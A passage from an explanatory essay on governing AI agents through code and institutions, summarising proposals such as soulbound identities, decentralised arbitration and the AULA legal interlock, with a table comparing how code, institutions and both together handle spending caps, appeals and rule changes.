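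International aviation is a good comparison for the second tier. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a shared framework.

One of the paper's examples shows why the tier matters. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers in an online marketplace. During negotiations that last several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

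If the buying and selling agents had belonged to the same company, a manager could have cancelled the order. In the marketplace, the buyer has to use the dispute process. The paper suggests that the agent should reconfirm its authority before committing, and that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period. In an open environment there may be no dispute process, and a court can help only if the buyer can identify the supplier.

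Technical controls are most dependable inside one organisation, where managers already choose the rules and can change them. Replacing institutions with code that needs no trusted official would be most valuable among strangers on the open internet. But nobody there can require every agent to carry an identity or obey a shutdown order, and the paper describes the shared identity and reputation systems as largely immature. A company can restrict its agent tightly, or it can adopt voluntary standards and help build those systems. Ethereum's users were in a similar position in 2016 and responded with collective action.

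A company can also misjudge its tier. If it builds a help desk for human customers and one of them sends an agent, the company no longer governs every agent in the exchange. The framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents, so it doesn't directly analyse a deal between two consumers' agents, such as the sale of a used bicycle.

### Distributed legal infrastructure

Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web*, propose a hybrid of code and institutions. They worry that an operator could keep an agent's skills and money while discarding the identity that carries its penalties, much as a dishonest business moves from one shell company to the next. Their design has five parts:

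- a "soulbound" identity, meaning a credential that nobody can transfer to another agent;
- machine-readable rules, which software checks before anyone deploys the agent;
- decentralised arbitration, inspired by Kleros, a blockchain service that draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens;
- market measures, including disclosure, labels, audits, competition policy and insurance;
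- portability, so that an agent's identity, mandate, evidence and past rulings stay with it when it moves to another platform or country.

Chaffer and colleagues compare agents to ships. Maritime law can hold a ship itself liable, which helps when its owners are distant or unknown. They would give agents a form of legal personhood as a practical way to hold them accountable, without making a claim about their moral status. But unlike a ship, an agent can be copied quickly and doesn't have to dock anywhere. A non-transferable credential stops an operator from selling a good reputation or passing it to another agent. Like a registry entry, though, it has little effect unless banks and marketplaces turn away agents without one.

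The design relies on people as well as code. Chaffer and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought the rule of law depends on cooperation between the people who write rules and the people who interpret them. The arbitrators would do much of the interpreting. Their rulings would be easy to carry out if software already held the disputed money, but the winner would probably need a court if the loser's money were in an ordinary bank account.

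### Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a hybrid that relies more on existing law. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) has three central components:

- An independent registry ties each agent to a person or company that is answerable for it.
- "Smart legal instruments" are contracts or company policies that place code beside terms in ordinary language.
- A "legal interlock" checks each act against those instruments. It can allow the act, deny it, refer it to a person or forward it to another system that holds missing information.

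In the paper's example, Alice is a bank's payment agent and Bob is the treasury agent of one of the bank's corporate customers. Without AULA, the two agents interact through access tokens, and the companies' credit agreement is in documents that neither agent can read during a payment. With AULA, both interlocks apply the same version of the agreement. If Bob requests more than its mandate allows, the software blocks the request before any money moves. Each company keeps a signed record, and the system compares the two records afterwards.

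A contract's code doesn't have to express the same terms as its ordinary language. In another example, a contract requires an agent to act "as a good agent", and the attached code requires it to call home five times a day for instructions on buying cinema tickets. The code tests only whether the agent called and followed the instructions. The parties can also name a person or an AI model to judge, before each act, whether it meets the wider standard. If they don't, a court can consider that later. By default, the ordinary language prevails over the code.

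This deals with incomplete contracts better than a pure smart contract does, because nobody has to reduce "a good agent" to a formula. But the paper acknowledges several limits:

- Badly drafted instruments can cause more harm than they prevent.
- For most transactions, the comparison of records finds a mismatch only after the act.
- A contract between two companies may not cover harm to a stranger, who would have to rely on ordinary law.
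- A reviewer can approve a request without reading it. The system records who approved it but doesn't prevent this.
- Unregistered agents stay outside the system, although registered ones can refuse to deal with them.

It is also unsettled whether the registrar must be independent of the companies that hold the live contracts and decide doubtful cases. The paper does argue that AI companies shouldn't own or run the legal infrastructure that governs them, because nobody should judge their own case. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way, but the results haven't been published. The paper also invites commercial discussions with governments and companies that might want such a system, so its optimistic claims need independent testing.

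### Five functions compared

In the table below, "code alone" means software that nobody has the authority to overrule, and "institutions alone" means people and rules with no automatic checks. Using a language model to assess an agent's purpose could improve the first column, and its assessments might often be right. But someone would still have to choose the model and decide what happens when the losing side objects.

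| Function | Code alone | Institutions alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap spending | Refuses every payment over the limit, even if the limit was a typing error | Can order repayment or punish overspending afterwards | A person sets and corrects the limit, and software applies it to each payment |
| Judge a purpose | Can test substitutes, such as the payee or the travel dates | A manager or judge can consider what the principal meant, but only in a small share of cases | Software handles clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a person |
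| Allocate a loss | Can divide money it already holds by a fixed formula | Can decide who was at fault and order them to pay, if they have the money | A contract or court sets the shares, signed records provide evidence and escrow provides the money |
| Hear an appeal | Can repeat the check, which gives the same answer on the same facts | Can hear new evidence and reverse the decision, but at a cost that rules out most small claims | Software holds the payment until an arbitrator decides, then carries out the decision |
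| Change a rule | Allows only the changes its programmers provided for, unless users switch to different software | A legislature, board or standards body can amend it, but agents may keep acting under the old version | The responsible body amends the rule, and software sends the new version to every enforcement point |
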